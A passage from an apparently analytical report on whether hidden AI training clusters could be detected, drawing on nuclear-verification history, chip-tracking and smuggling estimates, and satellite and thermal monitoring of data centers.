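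Inspectors then had to reconstruct years of production from the plant's records to check that South Africa had not kept any bomb material. Baker notes that South Africa's cooperation helped the IAEA learn what it takes to verify that a state has no undeclared facilities. The agency would have had much less information if the government had resisted.

The closest AI equivalent would be a well-known data center whose owner secretly uses part of it for a banned training run. Better searches for hidden buildings would not help expose such a run.

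### Combining several kinds of evidence

Outsiders rarely depend on one source, and several weak ones can add up to a strong search. If source i would expose a facility with probability pᵢ, and the sources are independent, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose satellite images have a 30% chance of exposing a secret plant within two years, purchase records 30%, informants 40% and intercepted messages 20%. If these chances are independent, the probability that all four sources miss the plant is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 24%. The search therefore has about a 76% chance of finding it, although no single source has more than a 40% chance.

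However, the sources are seldom independent. American analysts had dismissed calutrons as obsolete, and this mistaken belief led them both to misread the satellite images of Tarmiya and to pay too little attention to Iraq's iron purchases.

To add a blind spot like this to the example, suppose that in 30% of cases the owner does something that defeats every source, and that the sources work independently in the other 70%. Each source's probability of finding a plant in those other cases must then be higher to keep its average success rate the same. For satellite images, it rises from 0.3 to 0.43. The four sources together then find about 90% of the plants outside the blind spot, which is 63% of all plants. Adding more sources of the same kind could not raise the total above 70%.

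The formula also fails when one source is useless without another. At al-Kibar, analysts searched satellite images of the region only after reports of North Korean activity there. Suppose analysts get a lead 40% of the time and, when they have one, can identify the building from images 70% of the time. The formula treats these as independent chances of finding the building and gives a combined chance of 82%. If analysts need both the lead and the images, the chance is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%.

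### What a fruitless search proves

The same arithmetic shows how far a government should trust a search that finds nothing. If it thought beforehand that a hidden plant existed with probability q, and the search would find such a plant with probability d, the probability afterwards is

q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q)

If a government starts with a 10% suspicion, a search with a 90% chance of success that finds nothing lowers the suspicion to about 1%. A search with a 20% chance lowers it only to 8%, so the government has learned very little. If the four sources above all found nothing, the suspicion would fall to 2.5% assuming they were independent, and to 3.9% with the shared blind spot.

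Governments usually have to guess d, because nobody can test a national search against a known number of hidden plants. A single outcome is also little help in judging whether a guess was good. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among national security officials, describes a general who estimates a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses. He may have judged badly or had bad luck. Only many such judgements taken together can show which, and secret nuclear plants are too rare to provide them.

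A search can also wrongly flag lawful sites. Baker compares the task to screening for a disease, with a cheap test for everyone and a more expensive, more reliable one for those who test positive. Suppose a country has 5,000 lawful data centers and one hidden cluster, and a screening method flags 1% of the lawful sites and has an 80% chance of flagging the cluster. It would produce about 50 false alarms. Even if it also flagged the cluster, inspectors who chose one flagged site at random would have about a 2% chance of picking it.

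### How AI might change the odds of hiding nuclear work

Past detection rates may not last, because the technologies for hiding and finding nuclear work are both improving. Allison and Herzog built a simulation to explore what happens if they improve at different speeds. They define a Relative Advantage Index as

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

where P is a proliferator's ability to evade detection and D is the world's ability to detect. A positive value means that hiding is more likely to succeed. They start P at 20 and D at 50, so the index begins at −30, reflecting a general view among experts that detectors are ahead. The units are arbitrary, and the starting values are judgements, not estimates from past cases.

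P follows a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off. Allison and Herzog expect language models to replace some of the expert knowledge needed for a weapons programme. Companies have commercial reasons to keep improving the models at mathematics, coding and science, regardless of the effect on proliferation. D rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis such as Iraq.

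They compare scenarios ranging from "Limited AI", in which the technologies that help proliferators soon plateau, to "Transformative AI", in which near-exponential growth removes major obstacles to building a bomb. The scenarios also differ in how governments invest in detection. They conclude that early investment can still help, but that detection may eventually not be enough unless governments also control the technologies that help proliferators.

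With Allison and Herzog's starting values, the outcome depends heavily on the shape of the curves. If P doubled every year and D stayed at 50, P would catch up in about 16 months. A new detection system that raised D to 70 would delay that by only six months. But if P levelled off below 50, the detectors would stay ahead without any new system. Nobody can yet check the assumptions behind these results, and Allison and Herzog present the index as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast.

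They may also overstate how much evasion depends on expertise. Language models could help design a centrifuge cascade, but the owner would still have to buy materials, dig tunnels and trust workers to keep the secret. Those activities exposed Natanz, Fordow and al-Kibar. AI can also help searchers by scanning satellite images and trade records faster than people can.

### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

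Whether any of this applies to AI became a public argument in 2026. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argued that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives the common reason that AI is a general-purpose technology and nuclear technology is not. That is a serious objection to copying the IAEA, but it matters less for estimating how quickly outsiders notice large, secret building projects.

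#### Which nuclear system is the model?

The nuclear policy analysts Panda and James McKeon take a more sympathetic view in *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026). They complain that people who borrow from nuclear history often confuse the IAEA's inspection of civilian programmes with arms control, in which states check each other's compliance with agreed limits, sometimes through intrusive inspections and sometimes entirely from a distance.

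The distinction weakens the record as a guide to a deal between the United States and China. Most of the cases in the table concern states that had promised not to make nuclear weapons and were watched by much stronger powers. A treaty between two great powers would look more like the US–Russian missile agreements. Baker counts only one allegation of a serious secret violation under the three of those agreements that had extensive verification, when the United States accused Russia of developing and testing a banned missile. Inspectors under those agreements visited only declared sites and left the search for secret ones to satellites and other intelligence. The agreements' good record is therefore little evidence of how well inspectors could find hidden facilities.

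Panda and McKeon think politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and expect the same for AI. They still want technical work to start now, before any political opening, and propose exchanges between experts. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), Panda and the political scientist Christopher David LaRoche argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Domestic rules would also help a search, since a government that licenses its own data centers has a list of them to compare with what outsiders see.

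#### Inspections that reveal too much

A deeper objection comes from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who tried to explain why arms control is so rare. In their account, a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access provides enough assurance without exposing too much, and often none does.

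In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies this to AI by imagining an agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold. Data centers would keep tamper-evident logs, and a joint body would compare them with chip inventories. Every extra record would give more assurance but might also reveal something valuable about how a rival trains its models. Better AI analysis would increase that risk, because it could extract more secrets from the same logs. If the parties limited what they shared, domestic opponents could use the remaining doubt to demand more inspections.

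He illustrates the problem with the test-ban talks of 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides argued over how many inspections to allow each year. The Soviet Union offered three and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt was acceptable, rather than technical calculations. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

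Baker had already replied to part of this objection by pointing out that nearly all states have told inspectors where their civilian nuclear plants are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they based nuclear weapons. He also quotes an IAEA report that found no substantiated case of the agency leaking confidential safeguards information. He concludes that AI verification would be about as difficult as the checks that nuclear inspectors managed, provided that engineers first develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data on them. Governments must also first set up a modest verification system that they can strengthen later, since all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones.

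Those precedents show that states will sometimes reveal sensitive locations, but they do not fully answer Coe and Vaynman's argument. The states that accepted inspections are those for which the bargain worked, and Baker's record omits the many agreements that nobody signed. His plan also depends on mechanisms built into chips, so a hidden cluster could still use chips that lack them or that disappeared before the agreement began.

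#### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject verification altogether. They expect that China would cheat while American courts would force the United States to comply. They also argue that inspectors cannot count AI as they count missiles, since the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign. Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing the second argument, according to a note at the end of the paper.

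Dodge and Hochberg are right that a model's uses are hard to inspect, but the agreements that Daley and Baker discuss would monitor training on large numbers of chips, and Dodge and Hochberg themselves call hardware the most visible part of AI. They propose instead that the United States and its allies deny China cloud access, manufacturing tools and chips, including chips already in circulation. To enforce that, officials would have to find smuggled chips, and they would need to search even more than a treaty's inspectors would, because China gives them no right to inspect anything.

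Proposals for an AI treaty combine several sources of evidence rather than relying on satellites alone to find every cluster. This is a reasonable response to the poor detection rate of any one source. But combining sources helps only to the extent that they don't all miss the same clusters, and nobody has yet measured how much those misses would overlap for AI.

### Would a delay of years be tolerable?

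A delay in detection does harm only if it is longer than the time the owner needs. Outsiders took almost six years to identify al-Kibar, but they were still in time because Syria took even longer to build it.

If outsiders discovered half of all hidden projects within two years, roughly in line with the table, and the chance of discovery were the same every month, they would find a six-year project before its completion about 88% of the time. They would find an AI project with six months of construction and a one-month training run before it finished only 18% of the time. Allowing for undiscovered plants, which are missing from the table, would lower that figure further.

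If the cluster had 1,000 H100s and ran undetected for two years after that, it could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 operations. That is 25 times the upper threshold in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, and about six times the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1.

The delay would matter less for some purposes. An export-control official who finds smuggled chips after two years can still trace the seller and block the next shipment. A government that mainly wants warning of a rival's progress may also accept some delay, if it expects to catch up. Daley points out that this depends on whether a lead in AI is temporary. If a large enough lead became permanent, a warning after the training run would be little use, and the leading country would have little reason to agree to monitoring.

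A violation discovered late would also be harder to reverse with AI than with nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled its bombs, and inspectors could compare the remaining uranium with the enrichment plant's records. A government that had trained a banned model could hand over the chips and secretly keep a copy of the model.

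## What purchase and production records reveal about centrifuges and AI chips

A centrifuge plant can be too small and emit too little for distant sensors to find, but its owner still has to buy or make the parts. A plant with 1,000 P-2 machines needs 1,000 rotors, the cylinders that spin. Each rotor consists of two thin tubes of maraging steel, an extremely strong alloy, joined by a flexible section called a bellows. The plant also needs motors, electronics to drive them at very high frequencies, vacuum pumps, and pipes and valves that withstand uranium hexafluoride, a combination that few ordinary factories need.

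Analysts who see the orders can infer a plant's purpose from the type of parts and estimate its size from the number ordered. Western governments concluded from such purchases that North Korea was preparing for thousands of centrifuges, though they could not say where. Orders rarely give the plant's location, because the buyer can have everything delivered to a front company.

### The Khan network and Libya

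In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco. He took centrifuge designs and the names of parts suppliers home to Pakistan and used both to build the country's plant at Kahuta. From the late 1980s, he and his associates sold the technology to other countries, starting with Iran. Libya became a customer in 1997 and bought 20 complete centrifuges of an older model, the P-1, and parts for about 200 more. In 2000 it received two sample P-2s and then ordered 10,000.

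The network divided this order among workshops in several countries. A Malaysian factory machined aluminium parts. Its managers said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Workshops in Turkey supplied motors and electronics, and a South African firm built pipework to feed gas into the cascades and remove it. Much of the trade went through Dubai. Most suppliers handled only a few kinds of part, each with a plausible civilian use.

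Dividing the work also meant more people could expose the network. By 2000, British analysts knew that it was preparing to mass-produce centrifuge parts. CIA director George Tenet later said that American and British spies had penetrated it over several years. One of the reported informants was Urs Tinner, whom Lewis suspects of providing the first lead on Natanz. Tinner oversaw production at the Malaysian factory and said in 2009 that he had tipped off the CIA about a delivery to Libya.

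In early October 2003 a German-owned ship, the BBC China, was carrying five containers of the Malaysian parts to Libya. Its owner agreed to divert it to Taranto in Italy, where officials removed the containers. Later that month, Libya let American and British experts visit some of its weapons sites. On 19 December it announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

The seizure probably made it harder for Libya to deny what it was doing, but Libya had already approached Britain about its weapons programmes in March, seven months earlier. It wanted an end to sanctions, and the United States was about to invade Iraq. Nobody can say how much each of these contributed to the outcome.

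Inspectors then found that Libya had hardly begun to build its plant. It had completed one small cascade of nine centrifuges, which it took apart in 2002. It had received large numbers of P-2 parts, but not the rotors. Informants and shipping records exposed Libya's plan for a large enrichment plant before there was anything for a satellite to photograph.

Even with informants inside the network, governments did not find every container of centrifuge parts on the BBC China. One stayed aboard and reached Libya in March 2004, when the Libyans reported it themselves. Each shipment that intelligence agencies let through while watching the network could lead them to another customer, but it also helped that customer build centrifuges.

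### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 Iraq tried to buy 60,000 tubes of high-strength aluminium, and Western intelligence intercepted a shipment in Jordan. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted them for centrifuge rotors, because the alloy was suitable and Iraq had asked for unusually tight tolerances. Most US intelligence agencies accepted this conclusion in October 2002, and the tubes became a main piece of evidence for the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

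Centrifuge experts at the US Department of Energy disagreed. The tubes were 81 millimetres across and 900 millimetres long, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick, about three times as thick as they would expect in a rotor. Iraq had long made an artillery rocket from tubes of the same size and alloy. The IAEA concluded in March 2003 that the tubes were probably for rockets, and American investigators in Iraq agreed after the invasion. Iraqi engineers had tightened the tolerances to make the rockets more accurate.

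Iraq's secrecy about the purchase was also weak evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges. United Nations sanctions barred Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose, so it would have hidden a purchase for rockets too.

How strongly a purchase suggests a secret plant depends on how much more likely a state with such a plant is to make it than a state without one. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a state has a secret centrifuge programme. If a state with a programme is ten times as likely to place a certain order as a state without one, seeing the order raises that chance to about 71%. If it is only one and a half times as likely, the chance rises to about 27%. The CIA treated the tubes as strong evidence, like the first order, when they were closer to the weak evidence of the second.

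Software can now search far more trade records than analysts could in 2002. NTI's *Signals in the Noise* describes a two-year pilot project with the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a research group in Washington. Machine learning applied to more than four million records produced 50 new leads on possible nuclear trade. During the project, the US government added at least ten entities that the two groups had identified to an export control list. That suggests the method finds suspicious traders, although analysts following these leads still have to avoid the mistake the CIA made with the tubes. NTI goes much further and suggests that proliferators may one day be unable to evade detection.

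### States that need no foreign parts

The main reason to doubt that is Kemp's argument that nearly any state can now make simple centrifuges domestically, so trade records would not show them. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", which many or most developing countries could now match. The technology has not advanced for decades, while these countries' industries have improved. MIT News adds that existing non-proliferation policies would not have stopped the programmes he studied.

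The cases of Libya and Iran may overstate how well trade records reveal centrifuge programmes. Both states bought foreign designs and parts to save time, and those purchases left records. A state that took the time to build cruder centrifuges from ordinary materials would leave little for customs officers or software to detect. It would still need uranium, and inspectors could count centrifuges at the workshop if the state let them in.

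### Counting ore and rotors in Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers used both of these controls. For 25 years, it let the IAEA monitor all the uranium ore concentrate that Iran produced or imported, beginning at the mills. For 20 years, inspectors could also monitor Iran's production and stocks of rotor tubes and bellows, the centrifuge parts that are hardest to make. Iran had to declare the machines that shaped them, and a joint commission had to approve its imports of sensitive nuclear equipment. The IAEA sealed thousands of surplus centrifuges in storage.

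Inspectors could then compare the rotors they found with an expected total:

expected stock = opening stock + production and imports − broken machines

If Iran's halls and stores held fewer rotors than expected, someone would have to explain where the others were. Iran could have avoided such a gap by leaving the declared supply chain alone and building a second one in secret, with its own source of uranium, mill, conversion plant, rotor workshop and centrifuge hall. If outsiders had an independent 20% chance of finding each of those five places, they would have a 67% chance of finding at least one, compared with 20% if the centrifuge hall were the only secret site.

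Inspectors can use production records to check for hidden centrifuges only if the records have no gaps. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and the inspectors' records of the centrifuge workshops end in February 2021. If inspectors regained access, they could count the centrifuges Iran showed them, but they would no longer have a reliable production total to compare with that count.

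The audit could also tolerate some error, because a useful secret plant would have taken a large part of Iran's stock. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges in 2015, most of them an early model that performs roughly 1 SWU a year. A plant would have needed about 5,000 of those machines, or a quarter of the total, to perform the 4,800 SWU for one bomb within a year.

### Why chips are easier to track at the factory

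Advanced AI chips are much harder for a state to make domestically than simple centrifuges. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies can do each step of making them. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

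Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on dangers to human survival, propose tracking every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center and halting production if that fails. They believe a factory that could make frontier chips would today be too large and complex to hide. If the tracking worked, searchers would only have to find chips made before it began. Kemp's objection to relying on export controls would therefore apply much less to chips, at least for now.

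The supply chain already has some leaks. The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* describes a trade in standalone memory chips, which US rules ban companies from shipping to China. China also makes its own AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a Huawei data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, that runs on the company's own chips and has the computing capacity of about 77,000 H100s, or about 7% of Colossus 2's. Any agreement that depended on tracking chips would also need China to open its own factories to inspection.

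Component records could help inspectors check the chip count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much advanced logic, memory and packaging the leading chip designers use. If manufacturers sold many more memory stacks than the declared chips contained, inspectors would have reason to look for undeclared chips.

### From 20 million chips to one million

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimates to work out how many existing chips could be in hidden clusters. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch had traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. The remaining 4.5 million include 1.12 million that belong to China as a whole and 3.36 million that belong to other owners, some known and some not. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of this remainder can also be traced, "leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted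 for". They treat that figure as an approximate upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

The paper gives no calculation for the last step. To get from 4.5 million to one million, researchers would have to trace another 3.5 million chips, again 78% of those left. There is no obvious reason to expect the same success rate twice, since the remaining chips were the hardest to trace the first time. Elsewhere, the paper puts the number with no known owner at "hundreds of thousands to millions", which the data support better.

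If the estimate is about right, well-known companies own most of the world's AI chips, and nobody could have secretly collected five or ten million of them. But this limit is too high to be much help, because even a million H100s would draw 1 to 1.5 gigawatts, as much as the largest known AI data centers, and would be very hard to run in one place without anyone noticing the power supply.

It is also not a strict limit, because a chip can be traced to an owner without anyone having seen it. Epoch AI starts from chip makers' revenue and average prices, then divides the chips among owners using company statements, analysts' estimates and spending figures. For instance, Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch relies on analysts to split that half among them. A 5% error in the worldwide total would be about a million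 chips, as many as are left over at the end of Koopmanschap and Barten's calculation.

Even for the best-documented owners, chip estimates are too imprecise to rule out a hidden cluster. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, publishes unusually detailed figures. Epoch estimates that it had 520,000 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 507,000 to 534,000. That range spans 27,000 chips, enough for 27 clusters of the size that could break the treaty Scher and colleagues propose.

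Knowing who owns AI chips reveals little about where they are or what they are used for. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership rather than use, so it assigns chips that an AI developer rents to the cloud company. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch's separate survey of large data centers had located only 15% of the chips, or about 3 million. A government could therefore hide a cluster of chips that belong, on paper, to a familiar company. If that government were China's, the search would start with the 1.12 million chips assigned to Chinese owners, and knowing that they are somewhere in China would hardly narrow it.

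A secret enrichment plant would have taken about a quarter of Iran's centrifuges, while 1,000 chips are only 0.005% of 20.2 million. An audit could easily have been precise enough to expose the plant, but it would have almost no chance of exposing the diversion of 1,000 chips. To do that, it would need to track individual chips by serial number, as Koopmanschap and Barten propose for new ones, because estimates from company accounts will never be precise enough.

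### Newer counts

According to Epoch AI's more recent figures, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Customs records suggest that 72% of the capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. But roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing capacity still has no full breakdown by owner.

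The total is also growing so fast that any count soon goes out of date. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. If the untraced share stayed the same, untraced capacity would have grown by the same factor. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, one supplier, Broadcom, shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, equal to 2 million H100s and nearly as many as Koopmanschap and Barten's whole remainder.

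Fast growth would help inspectors who started tracking new chips today. After two more years at this rate, existing chips would make up only about 15% of the world's capacity. These untracked chips would gradually matter less under an agreement that covered only the largest clusters, but they would remain a problem until they wore out if the agreement banned training on a thousand H100s.

Smuggled chips need a separate estimate because the official figures for China leave them out. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Counted as individual chips, the range is 211,000 to 1.09 million. At the high end of that range, smuggling to China alone would account for all of the million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten have left over.

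Epoch reached the figure in two ways. In the first, it added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The adjustment for undetected cases affects the estimate most. If the reported cases actually brought 140,000 H100-equivalents into China, the total smuggled would be 175,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 560,000 at 25%, and 1.4 million at 10%. Epoch's central guess of 25% draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

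For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by how many chips each sold. Reporters had found roughly 70 to 100 dealers in 2024, some selling dozens of chips a month and others thousands at a time. The two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but both depend heavily on what journalists happened to uncover, and some of the same chips appear in both.

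### Restricted chips in trade records

In the C4ADS report *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese government records for restricted Nvidia chips and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 of them, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts that the buyers had placed through companies without the proper credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry.

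She also used trade data from Southeast Asia to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, which would be about 440 chips at the price the universities paid of around $30,000 each.

Together, the two searches found roughly 500 chips, about a thousandth of Epoch's central estimate of 466,000. Kondi says her counts almost certainly understate the trade, because they include only chips named in a document and, for the universities, cover only six months of records. The searches identified particular buyers and sellers and are good evidence that the routes exist, but the counts are no basis for estimating how many chips got through.

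Comparing two countries' records can reveal much larger flows. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion gap, because an exporter has a reason to misdescribe goods that the importer can declare openly. Customs offices also classify and value goods differently, so the gap alone does not prove that the servers missing from Malaysia's records held restricted chips.

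#### Megaspeed's missing chips

Kondi's third finding concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. She traced a network of owners who may have ties to China. Her research gives reason to check where the chips went, but no one can determine that from company records.

Nvidia tried to account for Megaspeed's chips by counting them. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips by November 2025 and that Nvidia's auditors found about 86,000. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified substantially all of the rest, but it did not say how many chips were in those warehouses. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

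The 50,000 chips unaccounted for would be enough for 50 clusters of 1,000. The manufacturer knew the buyer, the number of chips and the declared sites, but outsiders still cannot tell whether the chips were missing or only in storage. An inspector checking thousands of smaller buyers would face the same difficulty repeatedly.

Investigators can also check whether a suspicious buyer has enough electricity to run its chips. Grunewald describes a firm in Bangkok that reportedly received servers worth at least $2.5 billion. Running them would take more than 100 megawatts, and Thailand's data centers have a combined capacity of only a few hundred megawatts. A buyer without enough power for its chips has probably sent them elsewhere. This check works for very large orders, but a buyer of 1,000 chips would need only 1.5 megawatts and could easily claim to have it.

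Chinese companies can generally rent restricted chips in data centers abroad without breaking US rules, as Alibaba did from Megaspeed, so some users never need to move the chips. US policymakers increasingly favour tools that verify a chip's location, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026). These tools would not reveal this remote use, because the chips would be where their owner had declared them.

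Much of this evidence exists only because selling restricted American chips is not a crime in China. Dealers there advertise the chips, universities list them in public contracts, and customs officers record the imports. A government hiding a cluster from treaty inspectors could keep its purchases out of all those records. It might not need to buy any chips if it could take a thousand from a lawful data center that had a hundred thousand.

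## Tests of finding data centers from satellite images

Purchase records can show who bought AI chips but rarely where the chips went. Satellite images could show the location, and researchers have tested them on dozens of real data centers. Most published results are about measuring or monitoring data centers that analysts had already located, and there is much less evidence about finding unreported ones.

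### From a news report to a building

Epoch AI usually starts its search for a data center with text, according to its *Methodology*. Analysts learn roughly where a site is from company announcements, news, social media posts and other databases, then look for it in satellite images. For example, they learned from the New York Times about Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Once they knew that some were in Madison County, they scanned images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

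Analysts occasionally find a site by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites there.

From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory, but the combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and a substation nearby sets it apart. These features vary by country. In China, for instance, the substation is often inside a building, although its cables are still visible.

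Permits provide some details that satellite images don't show. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so a US data center normally needs an air quality permit. The application may give the number and size of the generators, the address, the owner and sometimes blueprints. Generator capacity used to be a good guide to a site's peak power, but the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup than they would need to run at full power.

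### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Because chips give off so much heat, the size of the cooling plant limits how many a site can run. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and size of its fans. Analysts then calculate

computing power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

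total power = computing power × peak PUE

Both results are in megawatts of electricity. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the site's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. Analysts assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless they have better information.

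Satellite images of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, showed seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated the cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Epoch AI had the true cooling capacity in only one other case, and the model was nearly exact there too. Where analysts had a less direct check, such as the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. These results make the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because Epoch adjusted it using the same reference data. Epoch more cautiously says that an estimate of computing power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For a site estimated at 150 megawatts, that range is 107 to 210 megawatts.

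Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, but a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Even an exact power figure would leave a site's computing capacity uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt and New Carlisle about 790, because they use different chips. Analysts often infer the type of chip from who owns the site, but they could not do this if the owner were unknown.

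Errors of this size hardly matter to someone following the AI industry. But treaty inspectors might be looking for 1,000 H100s, which need at most 1.5 megawatts. If the owner of a large legal data center secretly added that many chips, estimates based on cooling equipment would not reveal the addition.

### How much of the world's computing capacity the catalogue covers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a catalogue of 13 American sites with about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide. By September 2026, the catalogue covered 86 sites and 44% of the capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimated share for 3 December was 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

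That 46% is not a detection rate, because Epoch AI chooses which data centers to cover, favouring large ones and mostly leaving out those that opened before 2024. A site may be missing because nobody has looked for it. Other sites are so obscure that no news report or database mentions them. Many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant share of the world's chips.

The figure does show how much computing capacity the catalogue leaves out. If the uncatalogued chips use power at the same rate as the catalogued ones, they need almost 18 gigawatts, more than 10,000 times the power of a cluster of 1,000 H100s.

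### Watching construction from orbit

Satellites are better at following a building project than at finding a finished building, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The first of the two sites it examines is a 100-megawatt data center that Khazna is building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates.

| Date | What Khazna announced | What the images showed |
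|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Nothing yet | Two fenced construction yards |
| October 2024 | Construction had begun and the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025 | Outline of the site and disturbed ground |
| April 2025 | Steel structures were complete and the first phase was due in December 2026 | Foundations still unfinished |
| August 2025 | No announcement in the study | Steel frame nearing completion |
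| November 2025 | No announcement in the study | Roof well advanced |

The images contradict the ordinary reading of Khazna's claim, though the company may have meant something else by "steel structures". The images also suggested that the original opening date was unrealistic.

The other site is xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis. In April 2025, photographs taken from a plane showed 35 gas turbines there, although xAI had permits for only 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

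The study also estimates that a new substation at Colossus could supply about 150 megawatts, because it was roughly the same size as another substation whose capacity the local utility had published. The estimate matches the additional 150 megawatts that the utility had already announced for the site. This shows that the method is plausible, but it is not a blind test. The study is not fully independent of Epoch's work either, because its author had helped annotate Epoch's satellite images.

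Images taken during construction may show features that the roof later hides. The foundations of a data hall might show where the rows of racks will go, much as early images of Natanz showed the position of its underground halls. In Epoch AI's data, the largest sites took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt, so analysts have plenty of time to get such images.

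The Federation of American Scientists notes that smaller data centers can occupy existing commercial or industrial buildings and lack the features that make large ones recognizable. North Korea similarly put centrifuges in an old workshop at Yongbyon. Even very large data centers may look too generic for analysts to find without knowing roughly where to look.

### Is the site running?

Ordinary images show little about whether a finished data center is in use. Thermal images might show more, because chips and cooling equipment run around the clock. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings whose temperature stays within a narrow range all day.

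An AI data center should give off a much stronger signal than a centrifuge plant. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100 chips would draw about 10 megawatts and fit in roughly 2,000 square metres. That is 5,000 watts per square metre, half as much as in a diffusion plant but about 30 times as much as in a centrifuge plant.

Much of the evidence for thermal monitoring of data centers comes from companies that sell such monitoring. SatVu (2025) published a 3.5-metre-resolution thermal image of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas. The company claims that the image shows which parts of the site are active and which are dormant.

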